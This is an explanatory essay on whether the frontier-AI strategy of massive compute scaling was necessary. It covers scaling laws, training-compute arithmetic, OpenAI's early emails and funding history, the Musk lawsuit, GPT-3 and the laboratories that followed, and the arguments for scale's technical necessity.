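# The "scale at all costs" strategy in frontier AI and whether it was necessary

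## What scaling means and what it would mean for it to be necessary

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means making a model larger and training it with more data and computing power to improve it, while leaving the methods largely unchanged. The leading AI laboratories have relied on it heavily since 2020, when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3. Critics call the strategy "scale at all costs" and argue that the laboratories chose it freely. Defenders answer that nothing else would have produced the abilities of today's models, or that competition would have led anyone to do the same. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "necessary" means.

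### The vocabulary

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model's size usually means how many it has. Its training data is the text it learns from, which laboratories also count in tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run the model, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute can also mean the chips that perform these operations.

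In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining yields. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage. Inference compute is the compute the finished model uses each time someone runs it, and it grows when the model writes out long reasoning before an answer.

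Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one in twenty, the loss would be about 3.0. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which expresses the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among twenty equally likely tokens.

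### What a training run costs in compute

A simple rule gives the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting operations. To process one token, the model does roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more.

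*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's figure.

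Researchers still use the rule, but for "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, they count only those parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about four times GPT-3's compute, although Trinity Large uses far fewer parameters per token, so parameter counts alone are a poor measure of scaling.

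The same counting works for the other stages. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training on that token takes. Running GPT-3 on 900 billion tokens, three times its training data, would therefore take as much compute as training it did. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the total at eight or ten operations per parameter per token, depending on the method. A laboratory can scale any of these stages, and "more compute" has referred to different ones in different years.

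### What more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the models' shape, for instance making them deeper or wider at the same size, and found that shape hardly mattered. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and in a regular way. If the data is plentiful and the model is the right size for the budget, then

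loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

This is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts how loss falls as one of the inputs grows. The exponent is small, so the returns diminish steeply:

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 29.2% |
| about 1 million | 50% |

In *AI's Scale* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites an estimate that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years. A decade of growth at that rate would then halve the loss once.

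Small percentage reductions in loss matter more than they seem to, though. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard test text, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model, yet its loss was only about 16% lower.

The law was fitted to data, not derived from a theory of language or learning, and the last row of the table extrapolates it much too far. A slightly different fit in the same paper, with an exponent of 0.057, would reduce the millionfold increase to about 190,000-fold. Some of what people write is also unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and later versions of the law, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), add a floor below which no amount of compute can push it. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formula to fail at or before a point that works out to less than three times GPT-3's compute, give or take a factor of ten. Within that range,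 Brown and colleagues extended the trend by a factor of a hundred in compute and saw only slight departures from it.

The 2020 paper's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data did not last. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and use only twice the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that much more of the added compute should go to data. This implied that GPT-3, the best-known product of scaling, had used its compute inefficiently. By one of the paper's estimates, a model of that size should be trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, fourteen times as many as OpenAI used.

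Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it would keep improving performance on real tasks. For GPT-3 it mostly did, although the model still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Loss has since become a weaker guide to capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since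 early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Scaling did not necessarily stop in the flat years, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning use compute too. It is also too early to credit the recent drop to bigger runs, because OpenAI plotted its losses against date. Raschka says he would still like to see them plotted against training FLOP.

### Getting more from the same compute

Developers can also improve algorithmic efficiency, so that it takes less compute to reach a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates this from the price of hardware. Cheaper chips give more FLOP per dollar, while better methods and data give more performance per FLOP. One way to measure the improvement is to look for newer models that match an older model's ability with less training compute, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*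 (2025) does as a check.

Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth. If a laboratory uses ten times the FLOP of some base year, and its methods need a third of the FLOP they needed then, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Only the tenfold part is scaling in the strict sense. A good part of the argument over scaling is about how large that part has been.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is a simplification, because the two are not independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms differ greatly between small and large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example: a mixture-of-experts design might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. When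 a method helps only in large runs, the credit can't be cleanly divided between the method and the compute. A field that had only done small runs might never have discovered that the method worked.

### Three claims inside one word

People who call scaling necessary may mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them can be useless for the others.

Technical necessity is the claim that nobody could have reached these abilities without very large compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, sets out a strong form of the idea behind it, that intelligence is what simple learning algorithms produce when they run on varied enough experience at large enough scale. The claim can be tested only for a specific ability at a specific date, because what took a huge training run in one year may take a modest one a few years later. Scaling laws show that more compute was enough to lower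 the loss of one family of models, but not whether some other method could have achieved the same with less. Establishing necessity takes other evidence, such as what happened to the lower-compute approaches people tried.

Small models that match large ones sometimes refute the claim that scale was necessary. But many small models owe their abilities to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Their performance proves that a small system can have those abilities, but not that anyone could have built such a system without building the large one first.

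Scaling was competitively necessary if a laboratory that held back would only have been overtaken by one that did not. MacKenzie reports a widespread sense that AI is a winner-takes-all business, in which even a slightly better model brings outsized rewards. Under those conditions, a laboratory might have to scale even if a cheaper route existed, as long as scaling was faster. But this argument applies to a single laboratory facing the others, so it can excuse each laboratory's decision even if the field as a whole had a choice. It also depends on what the others would have done if nobody had shown them that scaling worked.

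According to the compute overhang argument, scaling early was safer because it let progress come in steps. If the laboratories had held off on large training runs while chips kept getting cheaper, unused computing power would have built up. Whoever finally used it could have produced a sudden jump in ability, with no intermediate systems to learn from. There was certainly room for such a jump in 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, trivial next to a large government programme, and judged that models with trillions of parameters were already affordable. It is less clear whether early scaling uses up an overhang, because laboratories that buy more chips also give manufacturers a reason to make more. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that scaling early was wise, not that it was unavoidable.

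### Using scale and maximising it

All three claims can be true of some scaling and false of the amount that took place. The phrase "scale at all costs" is a criticism of the amount. The notes to *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, use it to describe the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The guest was Karen Hao, a journalist whose book "Empire of AI" (2025) draws on 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future*. Hao presents the pursuit of scale as a choice made at OpenAI that was not necessary for the benefits of AI.

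No laboratory pursues scale "at all costs" in the literal sense. OpenAI, for example, did not retrain GPT-3 after finding that a bug had left some test questions in its training data, because retraining would have cost too much. The phrase more reasonably describes a laboratory's priorities. A laboratory can *use* scale, buying more compute when that is the best use of the next dollar after weighing the electricity, labour and neglected research, or it can *maximise* scale, treating growth in compute as the goal and fitting the rest around it. Altman came close to the second attitude when he wrote, in a 2025 blog post quoted by MacKenzie, that a developer could apparently spend any sum at all and still see "continuous and predictable gains".

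The two attitudes can lead to different systems even on narrow technical grounds. Maltese has about half a million native speakers, and much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation. Lonneke van der Plas, a researcher who works on the language, told MacKenzie that a developer who simply gathers as much of this text as possible ends up with a much worse model than one who selects it carefully.

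## How OpenAI chose scaling and how other labs followed after GPT-3

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest after five or six days of training on two graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were designed for video games, but they can do many multiplications at once, which is most of what training a neural network requires. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, helped found OpenAI in 2015. His emails are the best surviving record of how OpenAI came to bet on computing power.

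### Larger training runs, 2012 to 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train AlexNet and a series of well-known later systems. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, took more than 300,000 times as much. According to OpenAI's fitted trend, the compute in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, as Moore's law describes for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period.

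Better chips therefore explain only a small part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large experiments used ten to a hundred, and adding more to a single run helped little. New methods then made larger runs useful, and one search for better network designs used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

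OpenAI aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of two or three, and it chose systems that were famous and used a lot of compute for their time. It also appended a list of recent results that needed little compute, and commented that massive compute was "certainly not a requirement" for important work.

The research group Epoch AI later repeated OpenAI's analysis with more models and data up to early 2022. For the years OpenAI had covered, it found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, so OpenAI's arithmetic was sound. But over the whole decade the doubling time was 5.7 months, which is growth of a little over fourfold a year instead of tenfold. Epoch's preferred explanation is that a few systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute, including the AlphaGo programs, began a separate trend in late 2015, and that OpenAI fitted a single trend to both groups. Within the high-compute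 group, compute doubled only about every eleven months.

Given the correction, GPT-3 was not a great leap in the compute used for a single system. By OpenAI's figures, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 came out two and a half years later and took about twice as much. If compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have taken more than 300 times as much.

### Sutskever's emails

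The emails are public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing a selection of its founders' correspondence. It picked the emails to help its case and blacked out some passages. Still, Sutskever wrote them years before the lawsuit, and they contradict one another in ways that someone writing for a court would have avoided.

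In February 2016 Musk complained to Sutskever that the field was taking surprisingly long to work out how machines could learn concepts. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems, and that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He wrote that ideas came from top people, and that big clusters of chips were well worth having but "they play a less important role".

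Sixteen months later he said almost the opposite. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that "95% of progress" came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he argued, a large cluster let a laboratory run more experiments, which he considered a minor advantage, but couldn't make one big experiment finish sooner, so a university group could still compete with Google. Now several groups had learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors in a single experiment, a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle and no slower. As a result, the smallest cluster needed to compete was now ten to a hundred times larger. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times its GPUs within a month or two to have even a theoretical chance of finishing its projects. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to stop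 compute being a constraint.

Sutskever made the argument at greatest length in an email of 12 July 2017 with the subject line "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people, or more so, at nearly everything. He started from the rule of thumb that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, which he called a fact about human psychology. If an experiment runs much longer, researchers lose track of their thinking between attempts, and if it runs much shorter, they use a bigger model. He concluded that "hardware defines the surface of potential AI breakthroughs", meaning that the largest network a laboratory can train in ten days limits what its researchers are likely to discover.

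He thought AI needed ideas as well as compute. The same email lists several that were still missing: how to apply what a system learns about one thing to another, how to make it curious, how to get it to find underlying causes, and how to have it cope with situations unlike its training. He compared computers to particle accelerators, saying that physics involves more than building accelerators, but that nobody will find out how the universe works with one that is too small. He expected the right algorithms to turn up given enough hardware, because they had over the previous five years.

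The argument depends mostly on that last step, which extrapolates from one good run. His other forecasts in the correspondence give reason to doubt it. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should be consistently winning programming competitions, but neither had happened by 2020. He also promised a complete solution by the end of August to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, but researchers were still working on them years later. The email was partly a pitch to the organisation's main donor, which may explain some of his confidence.

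His request was modest by later standards. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million up front and another $5–6 million in running costs over the year. Spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially every year, though he had "reason to believe" that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. He estimated that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs and that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had around 100,000, which was 20 times the size of the cluster he wanted. He proposed closing the gap with better chips. One design, due in two years, would roughly match the next generation of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU. Another, from the start-up Cerebras, looked far better than either, and exclusive access to it would put OpenAI well ahead of its competitors.

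None of these emails discusses training a very large language model. Sutskever expected to reach AGI through self-play, in which copies of a program compete and so always face an opponent of their own strength. As late as January 2018, Brockman described self-play as OpenAI's credible path. OpenAI had decided to buy a great deal of compute before it knew which method would use it best.

### Dota 2 and the for-profit company

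The self-play project that used the most compute was a program for Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. OpenAI began with a simplified one-on-one version. Even that took more than a thousand processor cores per experiment, and the program improved with each added day of training. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players at the one-against-one game. That evening Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step, by which he meant a for-profit company. "This is the triggering event," he wrote. Brockman had noted after a meeting in July that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a non-profit might no longer be the right form. A week after that meeting, Brockman outlined a plan to Musk in which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit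 in AI research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project.

Musk and OpenAI's other founders fell out over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman nearly agreed, but in September 2017 they wrote to him that the structure could give one person sole control of AGI. Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and by OpenAI's account he proposed merging it into Tesla with an initial budget of $1 billion. The other founders refused, and he left in February. By December he thought OpenAI had no chance of mattering without a dramatic change, and he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough because "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

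Brockman's answer to the January warning is the most useful document here on whether OpenAI had to become a business. He wanted custom chips and a massive data centre within three years. He also wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a non-profit, since its duty was to humanity. But he reported that the possible backers he had talked to had an appetite for donating and a *very large* appetite for investing. Sam Altman, then working on a way to raise the money, settled on a "capped-profit" company, governed by the non-profit, that would limit what investors could earn.

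OpenAI (2019) announced the company that March. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, and that it had "decided to scale much faster" than it had planned at its founding. It said it would need billions of dollars for compute, staff and supercomputers. The following month, its Dota program beat the reigning world champions at the full five-a-side game.

### Microsoft's doubts and Microsoft's billion

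Most of the money came from Microsoft, which had already turned OpenAI down once. In a 2016 deal, OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and quickly used it up. In June 2017, Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for the Dota project, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire, a technology news site. After the August victory, Altman asked for compute worth about $300 million at list prices, Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) reports. Large customers pay less than list prices, but a month earlier Sutskever had budgeted less than $20 million for the year.

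Microsoft's executives worked out the cost of supplying OpenAI's computers for Dota and said no. Jason Zander, who worked on the cloud business, called it a non-starter. Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited OpenAI a year before and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes an email in which Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said he was "highly skeptical." He also complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a bucket of interchangeable GPUs. The executives seem to have worried most that OpenAI might take its business to Amazon and criticize Microsoft as it left. In the end OpenAI rented the computers from its rival Google.

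By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind, mainly because of Google. After looking into how Google trained its models, he "got very, very worried" about how far behind Microsoft was. He and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI. In GeekWire's account of their memo, Scott argued that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky, and that Azure needed a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google had such a customer in its own researchers. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

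OpenAI (2019) announced the investment in July, naming Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and promising a joint platform that would "scale to AGI". Hood told colleagues that the cap on profits was hardly constraining because it was larger than 90% of public companies, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly from selling computing to OpenAI. Within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it.

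Microsoft paid for the strategy when few people there believed in it. Scott testified in 2026 that "most of the people at Microsoft were very skeptical" that OpenAI's claims would come true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and compute, and it wanted giant data centres full of expensive machines. Scott and Nadella had some evidence for the claim about scaling by 2019, since OpenAI had published GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, that February. But fear of Google and of losing a showcase customer appears in the documents at least as often as belief in scaling.

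### What the trial settled

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and several of these people testified. Altman said that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The founders had also wanted one to attract talent, as Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without large amounts of capital. He replied that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat". He added, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer."

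The case ended without a ruling on any of this. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because of that finding, the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, and the judge dismissed that claim too. Musk said he would appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

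The trial is better evidence of what people believed about scaling than of whether they were right. Musk and OpenAI agreed on little except that AGI would cost billions. Neither had any reason to call a witness who would say that a lab with less compute could have done as well, so nobody cross-examined the founders on the point. Altman assumed the need for scale when he argued for the for-profit company. If OpenAI needed billions a year, investors were the most likely source, but the testimony doesn't establish that it needed that much.

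### GPT-3

OpenAI turned to language gradually. When Altman updated Musk in December 2018, he began with Dota and robot hands, and only then mentioned "fast progress on language" and the hope of a good dialogue program the next year. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger.

GPT-3's ability to do new tasks without further training was a surprise. Until then, researchers normally trained a language model again on thousands of examples of each task, such as translating or answering questions. With GPT-3, a user could put a few examples in the text the model was given to continue, and it often continued the pattern. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and tested it on eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to see how it changed with size.

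The most striking result was in arithmetic. After seeing a few worked examples, the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time. The largest got nearly all of them right, along with about 80% of three-digit additions. Nobody had trained either model to do arithmetic. In another test, people tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by human journalists. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

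Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla when the GPT-3 paper appeared, recalled that around 2011 progress seemed to depend on better algorithms, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-3 changed his view because it was a system that got better at a wide range of practical tasks if you just trained a larger one. He said the field had "flipped" and that "Better algorithms become a bonus, not a necessity", at least for the time being. He would now know exactly how to use the bigger computer, and would then ask for another.

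Karpathy's account goes further than Sutskever had in 2017. Sutskever wanted compute so that researchers could find the missing ideas, whereas on Karpathy's account the field could progress for a while without them. Karpathy was also recalling this four years later, after ChatGPT had made the lesson look obvious. And people changed their minds at different times. The largest training runs had been growing quickly since 2012, and Sutskever was asking for a bigger cluster three years before GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper added a public demonstration, on tasks anyone could understand, that spending more on compute would produce general ability.

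Not everyone drew that conclusion in 2020. In July, Altman himself wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that the model made very silly mistakes. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of the approach, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about, and showed it failing at simple physical reasoning. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September, and Musk complained that this seemed the opposite of open.

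### The other laboratories

Within two years most of the large AI laboratories had a language model of GPT-3's size or bigger.

| Date | Laboratory | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Huawei | PanGu-α | 200 billion |
| June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion (mixture of experts) |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
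| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | research model | 52 billion |
| March 2022 | DeepMind | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion |
| May 2022 | Meta | OPT-175B | 175 billion |
| August 2022 | Tsinghua University | GLM-130B | 130 billion |
| February 2023 | Meta | LLaMA | up to 65 billion |

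These labs came to the strategy in different ways. Meta copied OpenAI most directly, building OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3 at the same size and give researchers access to the result. Anthropic's founders brought the strategy with them from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who wrote "AI and compute" with Danny Hernandez, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including some who had led the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers. OpenAI's influence on Google is less clear, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, and the company had more chips than anyone. PaLM may have come as much from work already under way at Google as from OpenAI's example.

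Chinese models followed GPT-3 surprisingly quickly. Huawei published PanGu-α eleven months after GPT-3 and trained it on its own Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's GPUs. Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so comparing parameter counts overstates its scale relative to GPT-3.

From 2022, the parameter counts in the table mislead in the other direction, by understating the growth in training compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as GPT-3, to test its own finding that laboratories were making their models too large for their data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size, with about the same compute. DeepMind, and then Meta with LLaMA, had changed how they divided compute between model size and data, but they were still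 using more of it. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, Chinchilla took nearly twice as much as GPT-3, and the largest LLaMA took about 1.7 times as much. PaLM took eight times as much as GPT-3.

OpenAI, meanwhile, needed revenue. In March 2021, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in the company. The next year, the goal people inside OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice-presidents. Altman had told staff that OpenAI had to reach that goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Nadella wrote in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM, with OpenAI as the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony.

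On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman described it as a research preview built on existing technology, and it did not depend on another large increase in scale. OpenAI had used human feedback to turn a model from the GPT-3.5 series into a conversational assistant. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. By early February OpenAI was serving six million people a day, which was all its computers could handle, and had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up. OpenAI had previously wanted compute mainly to train models, but now it was short of compute to run one and had customers who would pay for more. Microsoft had announced its $10 billion investment in January.

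Competitors reacted within weeks. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, partly to pool their computing resources. Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March, Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later, and Alibaba followed with its own chatbot in April. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude but withheld its size and training compute, citing competition and safety.

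## The case that nothing but scale would have worked

People who think scale was technically necessary believe that clever ideas could not have produced today's models without very large amounts of compute. Several of them came to this view after seeing clever ideas fail. Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, worked for decades on neural networks that usually performed worse than other methods, and he assumed the algorithms were wrong. He told *Wired* in 2019, in a remark MacKenzie quotes, that "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale".

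The argument has four parts:

1. General methods that can absorb more computing power have beaten methods that rely on knowledge built in by hand.
2. The returns to compute are predictable enough for a company to finance.
3. Some abilities appear only in large models, so nobody could have studied them in small ones.
4. Many of today's efficient small models descend from large ones, so the cheap route opened only after someone had taken the expensive one.

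### Chess, Go and the bitter lesson

The historical claim comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers". Large-scale computation also won in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods had already beaten systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

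Sutton attributes the pattern to the length of a research project. Over a few years compute is roughly fixed, so building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to do better. Over a slightly longer period far more compute becomes available, but the hand-built system is too complicated to use it. He thinks only search and learning keep improving however much compute they get.

This history is hard to dispute, but it supports a weaker conclusion than people draw from it. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper. It is a case for choosing methods that will benefit as prices fall, which is different from a case for spending many times more each year instead of waiting. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in compute that OpenAI measured in 2018. Sutton's examples also all show hand-built knowledge losing, and few critics of scaling want to bring that back.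 They want general methods that learn more from less, and none of his examples tests those.

Dario Amodei reached a similar view before Sutton published his. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei recalled joining Baidu's speech-recognition group as a newcomer and trying the simplest experiments he could think of, such as adding layers or training for longer. The results improved very consistently. He assumed this was specific to speech recognition until he saw the same thing in Dota and robotics.

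Amodei then wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. He argued in it that clever new techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot, as he explained in Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Three of them are scale in the ordinary sense, namely raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training. The list also includes the quality and breadth of the data, an objective that can keep growing, and two items about keeping the numbers in the network stable. Amodei illustrates breadth with GPT-1, which was trained mostly on fiction and did not get much better at other kinds of text as it got better at fiction. That changed when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide sample of the web.

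The design of the network mattered too. In 2020 the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, guessed that older recurrent networks would probably have worked as well, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests instead that replacing LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with transformers made a huge difference that grows with the size of the run. If that's right, a laboratory that had scaled up LSTMs would have got steadily worse value than OpenAI did, and might reasonably have concluded that scaling was a dead end.

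Sutton himself seems to doubt that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed him, put a version of this objection to Amodei, saying that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special training environments to learn to use Excel. Amodei agreed it was a puzzle that models train on trillions of words and people don't, but he guessed that it didn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human learning and evolution, because a brain starts with a lot built in, while a network starts from random numbers.

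Humans prove that a learning system can get by on far less text than frontier models use, which matters to whether scale was technically necessary. It is much less clear whether anyone could have built such a system by now, and so far nobody has.

### A curve that investors could read

Amodei told Patel that researchers can sometimes predict loss to several significant figures, a precision he said you don't see outside physics. Kaplan writes that Anthropic can use this predictability to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A search for a better learning algorithm may succeed next year or never, whereas a lab that scales can tell an investor roughly what ten times the money will buy.

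The predictability of scaling is an excellent reason for a company to prefer it, but weak evidence that the alternatives would have failed. A laboratory could pass over a better route just because nobody could predict how well it would work.

Altman (2025) wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same fixed amount. If going from $10 million to $100 million raises intelligence by a certain amount, the next equal gain costs another $900 million and the one after that another $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks the word "log" should give readers pause, because it means diminishing returns.

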